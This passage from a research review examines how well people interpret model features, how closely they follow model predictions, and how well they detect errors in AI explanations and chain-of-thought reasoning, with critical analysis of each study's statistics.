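| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

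ViT-B, which is the same size as the foundation models, beat all four of them on the click score, plausibility and agreement. It also stayed first when the researchers rescored the clicks using heat maps from a different method. The smaller ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3 with the new heat maps. A heat map only estimates where a feature is active, so small differences in the click score mean little.

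People did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. Across the six models, this property correlated with the click score at 0.91 and with plausibility at 0.99. The unequal chance level can't explain the link with the click score, because it puts such features at a disadvantage.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations between the three human scores and performance at classifying images or dividing them into regions ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a substantial trade-off in which better-performing models are harder to understand.

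### Why confidence was a poor guide

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but of the six models, DINOv2 had the lowest click score and agreement, and the second-lowest plausibility. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

One possible reason is that example images often share an obvious subject that isn't what the feature responds to. If all nine photographs show birds, people may confidently write "birds" even though the feature responds to feathers or blue sky. Low agreement indicates a different problem, since each person can be sure of a different answer.

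In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's more confident answers were more often right for almost all of the models when the references were photographs. With synthetic references, this was true of two models at most. Confidence may therefore help distinguish a person's right answers from their wrong ones on a single model, while average confidence may still mislead researchers when they compare models.

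### Asking whether a feature looks interpretable

Prediction tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and a single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders have often used a cheaper method, showing people examples of what activates a feature and asking whether the feature looks interpretable.

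*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, a new type of sparse autoencoder, and used human raters to compare it with two existing types on a language model from Google. Five raters looked at text that activated a feature to different degrees, without knowing which type of autoencoder the feature came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature mostly represented one thing, and wrote a short explanation where they could. The three types received similar ratings, but the study had only 405 ratings, or 135 per type, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

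The main weakness of these ratings is that they have no right answer, which a larger sample would not have fixed. A rater could answer "yes" and write "words about taxes" without having to predict whether the feature would be active in a new passage about taxes. The rating shows that the rater saw a pattern, but people readily see patterns that aren't there, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their measures of interpretability reflect what makes an autoencoder useful.

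Ratings are more informative when they include a suitable comparison. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers mixed features from sparse autoencoders with ordinary neurons and rated them without knowing which was which. They might still have recognised typical features, so they also recruited 16 people who weren't experts in the field. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer of the network. If raters saw patterns in everything, they should have rated the neurons just as highly. This is good evidence that the features look more coherent, but not that people could predict when a feature will be active.

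Researchers could test that with little extra work in a rating task. They could show people five passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask them to pick the odd one out instead of rating whether the feature looks interpretable. Chang and colleagues used a similar task with words.

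## Following the model's predictions

A loan officer who understands the bank's model still has to decide whether to act on its output. Researchers study this kind of decision by showing people a model's output and then asking for their own answer. Unlike in forward simulation, participants try to judge the case correctly, and researchers measure how closely they follow the model.

### Deviation and weight of advice

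When the answer is a number, researchers use two measures. Let *m* be the model's prediction, *u1* the answer a participant gives before seeing it, and *u2* the participant's final answer.

deviation = |*m* − *u2*|

weight of advice = |*u2* − *u1*| ÷ |*m* − *u1*|

Deviation is the distance between the model's prediction and the participant's final answer. Weight of advice is how far the participant moves from their first answer toward the prediction, divided by the distance between that first answer and the prediction.

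Suppose a model predicts a price of $1,000,000 for an apartment. One participant first estimates $700,000, then moves to $850,000 after seeing the prediction. Another estimates $850,000 at the start and stays there. Both final estimates deviate from the prediction by $150,000. But the first participant moved $150,000 out of a possible $300,000, a weight of 0.5, while the second has a weight of 0. Deviation therefore can't distinguish someone who was influenced by the prediction from someone whose estimate was already that close to it.

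Weight of advice can be undefined or misleadingly large when a participant's first answer is close to the model's prediction. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the model predicts $1,000,000 and someone moves from $990,000 to $1,010,000, the weight is 2, although the person hardly changed their mind. The formula also ignores direction. With the same prediction, a participant who moves away from it, from $700,000 to $550,000, gets the same 0.5 as one who moves towards it, from $700,000 to $850,000.

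Researchers handle these problems in different ways. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded cases in which the first forecast was within five units of the advice, and limited all weights to between 0 and 1. Under these rules, people gave a personal AI an average weight of 0.41. The estimate from a statistical model fitted to the same rounds was 0.55, with a margin of error wide enough to include 0.41. Weights from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

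Neither measure suits a yes-or-no decision such as approving a loan. For these decisions, researchers usually count how often people's final answers agree with the model's, or how often people switch to the model's answer after first giving a different one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the second count the switch fraction.

### The apartment-price experiments

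Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these measures to test a common assumption, which is that people will follow a good model more closely if they can understand it. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first, people estimated New York apartment prices with a two-input or eight-input model, whose formula was either visible or hidden. The two-input formula was:

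price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-input formula kept these three numbers and added terms for inputs such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the price |
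|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible formula | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight inputs, visible formula | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, hidden formula | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight inputs, hidden formula | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than everyone else. They still missed by $132,000 on average, although they could have calculated the predictions from the numbers on the screen. People who saw the formula with all eight terms did worse than people who saw no formula.

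Contrary to the researchers' other prediction, people with the short, visible formula didn't follow the model more closely than people with the long, hidden one. They deviated from the model's predictions by $155,000, compared with $151,000 for the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This null result is much more informative than those of the small studies common in this field. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the short, visible formula could have reduced deviation by at most about $10,000, less than 1% of the average price.

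The model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000. People with a model did much better than people without one, but worse than if they had copied its predictions.

People with the short, visible formula were more confident that the model's predictions were right than people with the long, hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow those predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

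That experiment tested 750 new participants to see whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided all prices by ten, which brought them close to the US median, and changed almost nothing else. The model was again easiest to predict when its formula was short and visible, but people still didn't follow its predictions more closely.

### Missing a large mistake

The last two apartments in both experiments were unusual, and the models overpriced them. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-input model valued it at $1,190,000 and the eight-input model at about $1,100,000. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models valued it at about $1.5 million, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's size.

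Participants who notice the model's mistake should give a much lower price than the model does, so a large deviation here suggests they noticed it. The researchers suspected that showing people the formula would help them catch the mistake.

In both experiments, people who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups' deviations from the model's prediction did not differ clearly, but people who could see the formula were further from the true price. Deviation may not reflect this difference because it ignores direction, so an estimate $200,000 above the model's prediction counts the same as one $200,000 below.

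People without a model came closer to the true price of the two-bathroom apartment than any group that had one. The researchers suspect anchoring, where people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it.

In the third experiment, which had 1,000 participants, the effect of the visible formula on mistakes disappeared. This experiment measured weight of advice, so the researchers needed first answers, which they collected for all twelve apartments before introducing the model. A small earlier trial had shown them the problem with alternating between first and final answers. People with the short, visible formula had picked up its numbers along the way, and their later "first" answers were already closer to the model's predictions.

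The average weights were 0.64 for both visible formulas, 0.55 for the hidden two-input model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input model. The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was not significant, which matches the earlier results for deviation. Another group saw the hidden eight-input model's predictions labelled as a human expert's and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

However, the claim that seeing the formula made no difference to how closely people followed the model depends on that planned comparison. In the appendix's comparison of both visible groups with both hidden ones, people who could see the formula gave the model significantly more weight (p = .001) and deviated less from it. But in the same combined comparison for the first experiment, people who saw the formula deviated more on ordinary apartments (p = .016). These differences in deviation are only about 1% of the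 price. They suggest that seeing the formula can make people follow a model slightly more or less closely, depending on the procedure.

### Too much to look at

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why seeing the formula had kept people from noticing the mistake in the first two experiments but not in the third. One is information overload. A screen full of numbers may distract people from the odd fact that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had studied each apartment before they saw any formula.

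The other reason is that participants anchored on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, they guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and the guess stayed on the screen. People who could see the formula guessed the inflated price fairly accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see it guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

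The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Its 800 participants used only the two-input model and did not guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a message that flagged unusual apartments as possible outliers. The test included the earlier three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average price people gave.

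| Apartment | Model's prediction | Visible formula, no message | Hidden formula, no message | Visible formula, message | Hidden formula, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula were again closer to the inflated prices than those who didn't, by $110,000 for both apartments. Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one can't fully explain the gap. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a statistically insignificant $50,000 for the smaller one.

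This fits the overload account well but doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't track where people looked. Telling people that an apartment is an outlier also suggests that the model may be wrong about it, so the message could have worked by reducing their trust in a formula that had looked convincing. For the smaller apartment, the drop from $110,000 to $50,000 is also small enough to be due to chance. The harm appeared in three of the four experiments, so it is better established than its cause.

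The practical suggestions don't depend on which account is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They still see good reasons to make the formula available, having used it themselves to find that the model overvalues bathrooms and to design the test apartments. Their participants were also lay people who used a simple model for a short time, and an estate agent might have noticed the error immediately.

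### When following is a mistake

A small deviation from the model's prediction was good for the ordinary apartments and bad for the unusual ones. Any measure of how closely people follow a model is ambiguous in the same way, because following the model is good only when the model is right. If an explanation raises agreement with the loan model from 80% to 90%, the bank can't tell from that increase alone whether its officers now accept more of the model's good decisions or more of its bad ones.

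Researchers define appropriate reliance as following a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Psychologists use the "broken leg problem" to illustrate why people sometimes need to override a model. A formula may predict very well how often people go to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula's prediction for that person.

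Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by calculating separately how often people agree with the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this does not distinguish between people the model influenced and people who would have made the same decision without it. A loan officer who accepts a wrong refusal may have been misled by the model, or may have been about to refuse the loan anyway.

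They therefore ask for a first answer and look only at cases in which it differs from the model's. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the model was wrong

Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications, sees the model's output for each, and decides again.

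| First answer | Model's output | Applications | Officer's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Unchanged |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Unchanged |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the model's answer in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the first answer in 7 |

Relative AI reliance is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10 = 70%. When the officer's first answer differed from the model's, the officer usually kept their own answer, even when the model was right. Simple agreement can make the officer seem to accept almost anything, because the officer ends up agreeing with 68 of the model's 80 right outputs (85%) and 13 of its 20 wrong ones (65%). But the officer had made 10 of those 13 mistakes before seeing the model's output.

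Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Ten used the broad definition, which counts every accepted mistake as overreliance, and ten used the narrower definition of Schemmer and colleagues. A reader comparing overreliance figures from two studies has to check that both use the same definition. In the example, the officer overrelies on the model 13 times by the broad definition and 3 times by the narrow one.

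### Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified a review, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. Half of the participants also saw the words that LIME had marked as important to the model's answer. The model classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half.

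| | Model's answer only | Model's answer with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in switching to right answers was borderline significant (p = .05), and the small fall in keeping right answers was not significant (p = .54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the model more. They also interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

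People without explanations kept a right first answer 71.9% of the time when the model was wrong, so they switched to its wrong answer 28.1% of the time. They switched almost as often when the model was right (29.6%). They were reluctant to change their answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Switching at random in 30% of disagreements would have produced nearly the same two scores.

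The rates therefore must be read together, much as researchers pair hit and false-alarm rates when they study error detection. With explanations, people switched in 38.9% of cases when the model was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, so they seemed to distinguish a little better. The two rates alone are too imprecise to establish this, because a rough calculation suggests that the share of right answers people kept could have fallen by as much as 10 points. Accuracy is better evidence, since it rose by 2.5 points after people saw the advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after they saw it without them, a significant difference (p = .02). The benefit is still small on a task where people do little better than guessing, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

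Later experiments suggest that explanations often make people follow the model more, whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature attributions, but they were worse at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The effect of explanations on following did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so the results do not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

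Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across the studies they reviewed. Making people think before they accepted an answer, or giving them a second opinion, seemed to help more. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Someone who can't judge a hotel review without help has little basis for judging an explanation of it.

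Asking participants for a first answer also changes how they behave. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already given an answer may stick to it, which could explain why their participants switched so rarely. The apartment experiments also suggest this, since seeing the formula did no harm to people who had given their own prices first. Officers who normally see the model's output as soon as they open an application may rely on it more than a two-step study suggests.

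### Answers from a language model

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but needn't describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how such reasons affect which answers people accept. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took its responses to be at least partly an account of how it had reached the answer.

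In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response prepared in advance and attributed to an invented language model. The response's answer was right for four questions and wrong for four. Each response came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

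| Model's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with the model's answers, both right and wrong. For wrong answers, agreement rose by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them. The 4.6-point increase alone could be chance, but the two increases together are hard to dismiss as chance. Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the model was wrong.

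Sources shown without an explanation had a more useful effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a system whose links don't support its claims.

The way Kim and colleagues chose questions helps explain why people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have given the wrong answer without any help. The study didn't collect participants' answers before showing them the model's, so its 78.2% agreement with bare wrong answers doesn't separate people whom the model misled from people who already held the same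 false belief. The comparisons between columns are sound because the researchers assigned the types of response to questions at random, but the percentages are a poor measure of how gullible people are.

Some explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, the model said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. This suggests that a visible flaw in an explanation can help people catch a mistake. But Kim and colleagues didn't create the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three of the twelve questions. Those questions may have differed in other ways, such as being easier to answer with common sense.

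Sources can expose a mistake only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for people who had links but didn't click. That difference may overstate the benefit of reading, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

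## Detecting errors in individual outputs

Loan officers have to notice a model's mistake before they can override the model. The apartment-price experiments tested whether people notice mistakes indirectly, by measuring how far their estimates moved away from an inflated price. An error detection task tests this more directly by asking participants which outputs in a series are wrong. Some researchers also ask where each mistake is.

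### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose two groups check the same 100 decisions by the loan model, 40 of which are wrong. One group also sees explanations. When a participant flags a decision as wrong, it counts as a hit if the decision is wrong and a false alarm if the decision is right.

hit rate = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = right outputs flagged ÷ all right outputs

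| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged, out of 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Right decisions flagged, out of 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.09 | 0.84 |

People with explanations also flagged half of the right decisions, so they may have caught more errors just because they had become more suspicious. A higher hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped, since someone who flags every decision has a hit rate of 100% without telling wrong decisions from right ones.

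The last row of the table separates ability from suspicion. It comes from signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s that *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) applies to people who use warning systems. In this theory, each output gives a person a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the person flags it if the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average impression from right ones, in standard deviations:

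d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(60%) = 0.25, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(20%) = −0.84. Without explanations, d' is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, and with them it is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. A d' of 0 means that a person flags right and wrong outputs equally often. The explanations made people more willing to flag decisions but slightly worse at telling wrong ones from right ones.

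If a participant catches all 40 errors, z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors before dividing, which gives a hit rate of 40.5 ÷ 41, or 98.8%.

Readers also have to check what a study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. By these definitions, the group without explanations has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, but its d' is still 1.09.

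A hit can be a lucky guess by someone who distrusts everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as checkers, therefore separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the checker also names what is wrong.

### Judging a classification by its explanation

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell correct image classifications from incorrect ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Most used photographs of birds from 200 species, which few participants could have identified. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

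The study compared four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps of the image regions that count towards a class. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the model treats as typical of a class. ProtoTree arranges its comparisons as a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they doubted the prediction. The d' values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

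| Explanation | Wrong predictions doubted (hits) | Right predictions doubted (false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 42.4% | 24.4% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 46.4% | 26.8% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 37.2% | 34.0% | 0.09 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim, Meister and colleagues call confirmation bias. This reluctance to doubt could reflect a reasonable assumption that the model is usually right. The low sensitivity is more concerning, because it means that people's doubts had little to do with whether the prediction was wrong.

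In the distinction task, participants saw four possible classes for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would score 25%. With Grad-CAM, participants scored 71.2% when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong.

Participants also had to say which of the four classes the model had chosen, and their answers help explain the drop. With Grad-CAM, they identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time even when the model was wrong. The map for that choice apparently tended to look the most convincing, whether or not the choice was correct. Anyone who picks the most convincing map will then do well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong, so the 71.2% isn't evidence that people could detect errors.

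People did poorly with ProtoTree even though they understood decision trees, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple one. They may have struggled because their ratings of how similar a prototype was to part of the photograph were almost unrelated to the model's (a correlation of 0.06), so a match that counted heavily in the model's prediction could look arbitrary to them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for hiding how strongly each prototype matched and for sorting the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. HIVE's researchers had simplified the displays after pilot studies. The full ProtoTree's 511 decision points had overwhelmed people, so participants made only the last two decisions. The objection is fair in that the simplification limits what can be concluded from the scores about the original models,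 but lay people seem unlikely to have done better with the full display.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate, for low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate, for high-risk uses.

### Flaws in a model's written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. This may help readers catch wrong answers, but only if they notice flawed steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such steps, using 800 online workers. Each worker saw one picture with a short text about a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning.

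The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors and edited some of it to introduce one of three flaws. An omission skips a premise that the conclusion needs. A contradiction makes the reasoning conflict with itself. A hallucination adds a detail that appears in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system with similar judgments. The d' values below count flags on unedited reasoning as false alarms.

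| Reasoning | Flagged as flawed | d' | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed omissions much less often than the other flaws. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to find an omission they have to think of what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. Park and colleagues concede, however, that readers may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention, in which case not flagging them was hardly a mistake.

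The yes-or-no question also gave people credit for flagging flawed reasoning without finding the flaw. Someone who disliked the verdict could have answered "yes" for that reason alone, so the share who found the contradiction could be lower than 69%.

Participants who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much (3.12) as those who read reasoning without flaws (3.23), while those who flagged one trusted it far less (1.99). Participants missed the flaw and gave a high rating for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction, and 13.0% with a hallucination. Nearly all of this difference arises because people missed more omissions. Among those who missed the flaw, a similar share gave a high rating for all three types, roughly 39% to 47%.

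People's trust was closely correlated with whether they agreed with the verdict (0.82), which supports Park and colleagues' conclusion that people often equate the two. But their claim that people do this whatever the flaws in the reasoning is too strong. Trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or hallucination, so people did respond to flaws they saw.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants flagged an error 50.4% of the time when it used words like "might", and 40.5% of the time when it used words like "definitely". These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so they combine correct flags with false alarms. Confident wording may have made people worse at recognising flaws, or only less willing to flag anything.

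In a test that used language models in place of people, a model given a list of error types to look for caught 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean reasoning. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50%. The hit rate rose, but d', which measures how well the model distinguished omissions from clean reasoning, fell from about 1.65 to 1.28.

### Six ways to set out the same reasoning

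A clearer layout might help people find errors they would miss in a block of text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six solution formats with 50 participants recruited from university classes. GPT-5 attempted problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in all six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly every time. They then planted one error in some of the solutions. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each solution, they named the step that contained an error, answered "no error", or said they couldn't tell, and the researchers counted "couldn't tell" as flagging an error.

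The table gives raw counts because the groups are small. The d' values include the correction for extreme rates. The last column shows how many people chose each format as the most helpful overall. The other five participants saw no difference.

| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | d' | Right step, when people named one | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
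| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 2.7 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 2.6 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several chains and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 2.6 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 2.4 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 2.1 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| A general template, then filled in | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 2.5 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

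Lim and colleagues conclude that the plain chain of thought is the best format for checking answers, partly because it had the fewest false alarms. This is weak evidence, since the best and worst formats differ by only three false alarms. People also caught slightly fewer errors with the plain chain than with any other format, and its d' is no higher than a direct answer's.

The evidence on finding the step with the error is better. People who named a step in a plain chain almost always identified the correct one, compared with little more than half of those who used a plan or a template. But the planted errors may have been easier to locate in some formats than others.

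People found more than 90% of the errors in every format, probably in part because they saw the same problem six times. If one solution gives 5 + 7 as 13 and the others give 12, a reader can spot the mistake without following the reasoning. Someone who asks a language model a question normally sees only one solution.

The plan format was the most popular, only two votes ahead of the plain chain, even though people often picked the wrong step when using it. The mismatch between preference and performance is less clear for the other formats. People's preferences were a poor guide to false alarms, but they had some value for locating errors. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, with 13 votes, and they found the right step in that format in 19 of 21 cases.

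### Judging an answer and getting it corrected

Detecting an error is usually only a step towards fixing it. Philipp Schröppel's *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured both detection and correction in a trial of a new format for solutions to school-level maths problems. The format splits the reasoning into steps that a reader can check one at a time. Each step has its own goal, premises and result, and clicking on a part highlights the earlier parts it depends on.

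Each participant checked four solutions by the language model Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong. If they judged a solution wrong, they wrote feedback on the faulty step, and the model redid the solution from that step. Judgment accuracy was the share of the four original answers that a participant judged correctly. Correction likelihood was the share of wrong answers that the participant's feedback turned into right ones, calculated only for participants who recognised at least one mistake.

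| Measure | New format (37 people) | Ordinary chain of thought (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment accuracy | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Correction likelihood | 0.36 (13 people) | 0.60 (24 people) |
| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |

People rated the new format significantly higher for ease of use and usefulness, but they scored lower at judging and correcting answers. Neither drop was statistically significant, and with only 13 people in one group, the correction score is too imprecise to show much. The new solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out their benefits.

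The numbers in brackets may be the most informative part of the table. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of the two wrong answers they saw, compared with 24 of 43 with ordinary reasoning. Together with the accuracy scores, these counts imply that people with the new format caught only about a quarter to a third of the wrong answers and accepted nearly all of the right ones. Accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 0.50, so their score of 0.62 is low.

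Correction likelihood also leaves out everyone who missed both mistakes and so corrected nothing. A format could score well by helping a few skilled readers, even if everyone else accepted wrong answers. The share of all wrong answers that are corrected would be a safer measure.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

The participants in this trial had to find mistakes that Llama had made, while Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues planted the errors in their studies. Researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is and can compare different kinds of error on similar material. But a planted error may stand out, because the surrounding text comes from a correct solution. When a model makes a mistake, it may build the rest of its argument on that mistake, so the whole argument seems consistent. A model's own reasoning can also contain several flaws, some of them debatable.

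The solutions in these experiments are also short, averaging about four steps in the study by Lim and colleagues. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe current models whose reasoning runs from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. They asked nine experienced users to look for errors in an example of such reasoning. The users found it long and repetitive, and when the model went back and corrected itself, several couldn't tell which earlier claims a conclusion rested on. People who can find a wrong sum in a four-step solution may therefore miss one in reasoning this long.

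Researchers also tend to include far more errors than people would normally meet. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each checked ten solutions to maths problems. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive layouts, which added colour coding and a summary of the problem. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the study's collection contained a planted error. If participants were shown errors at the same rate, someone who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, although they would also have had to find the faulty step. The layouts may well have helped, but the result would be more convincing with separate figures for how often people caught errors and how often they rejected correct solutions.

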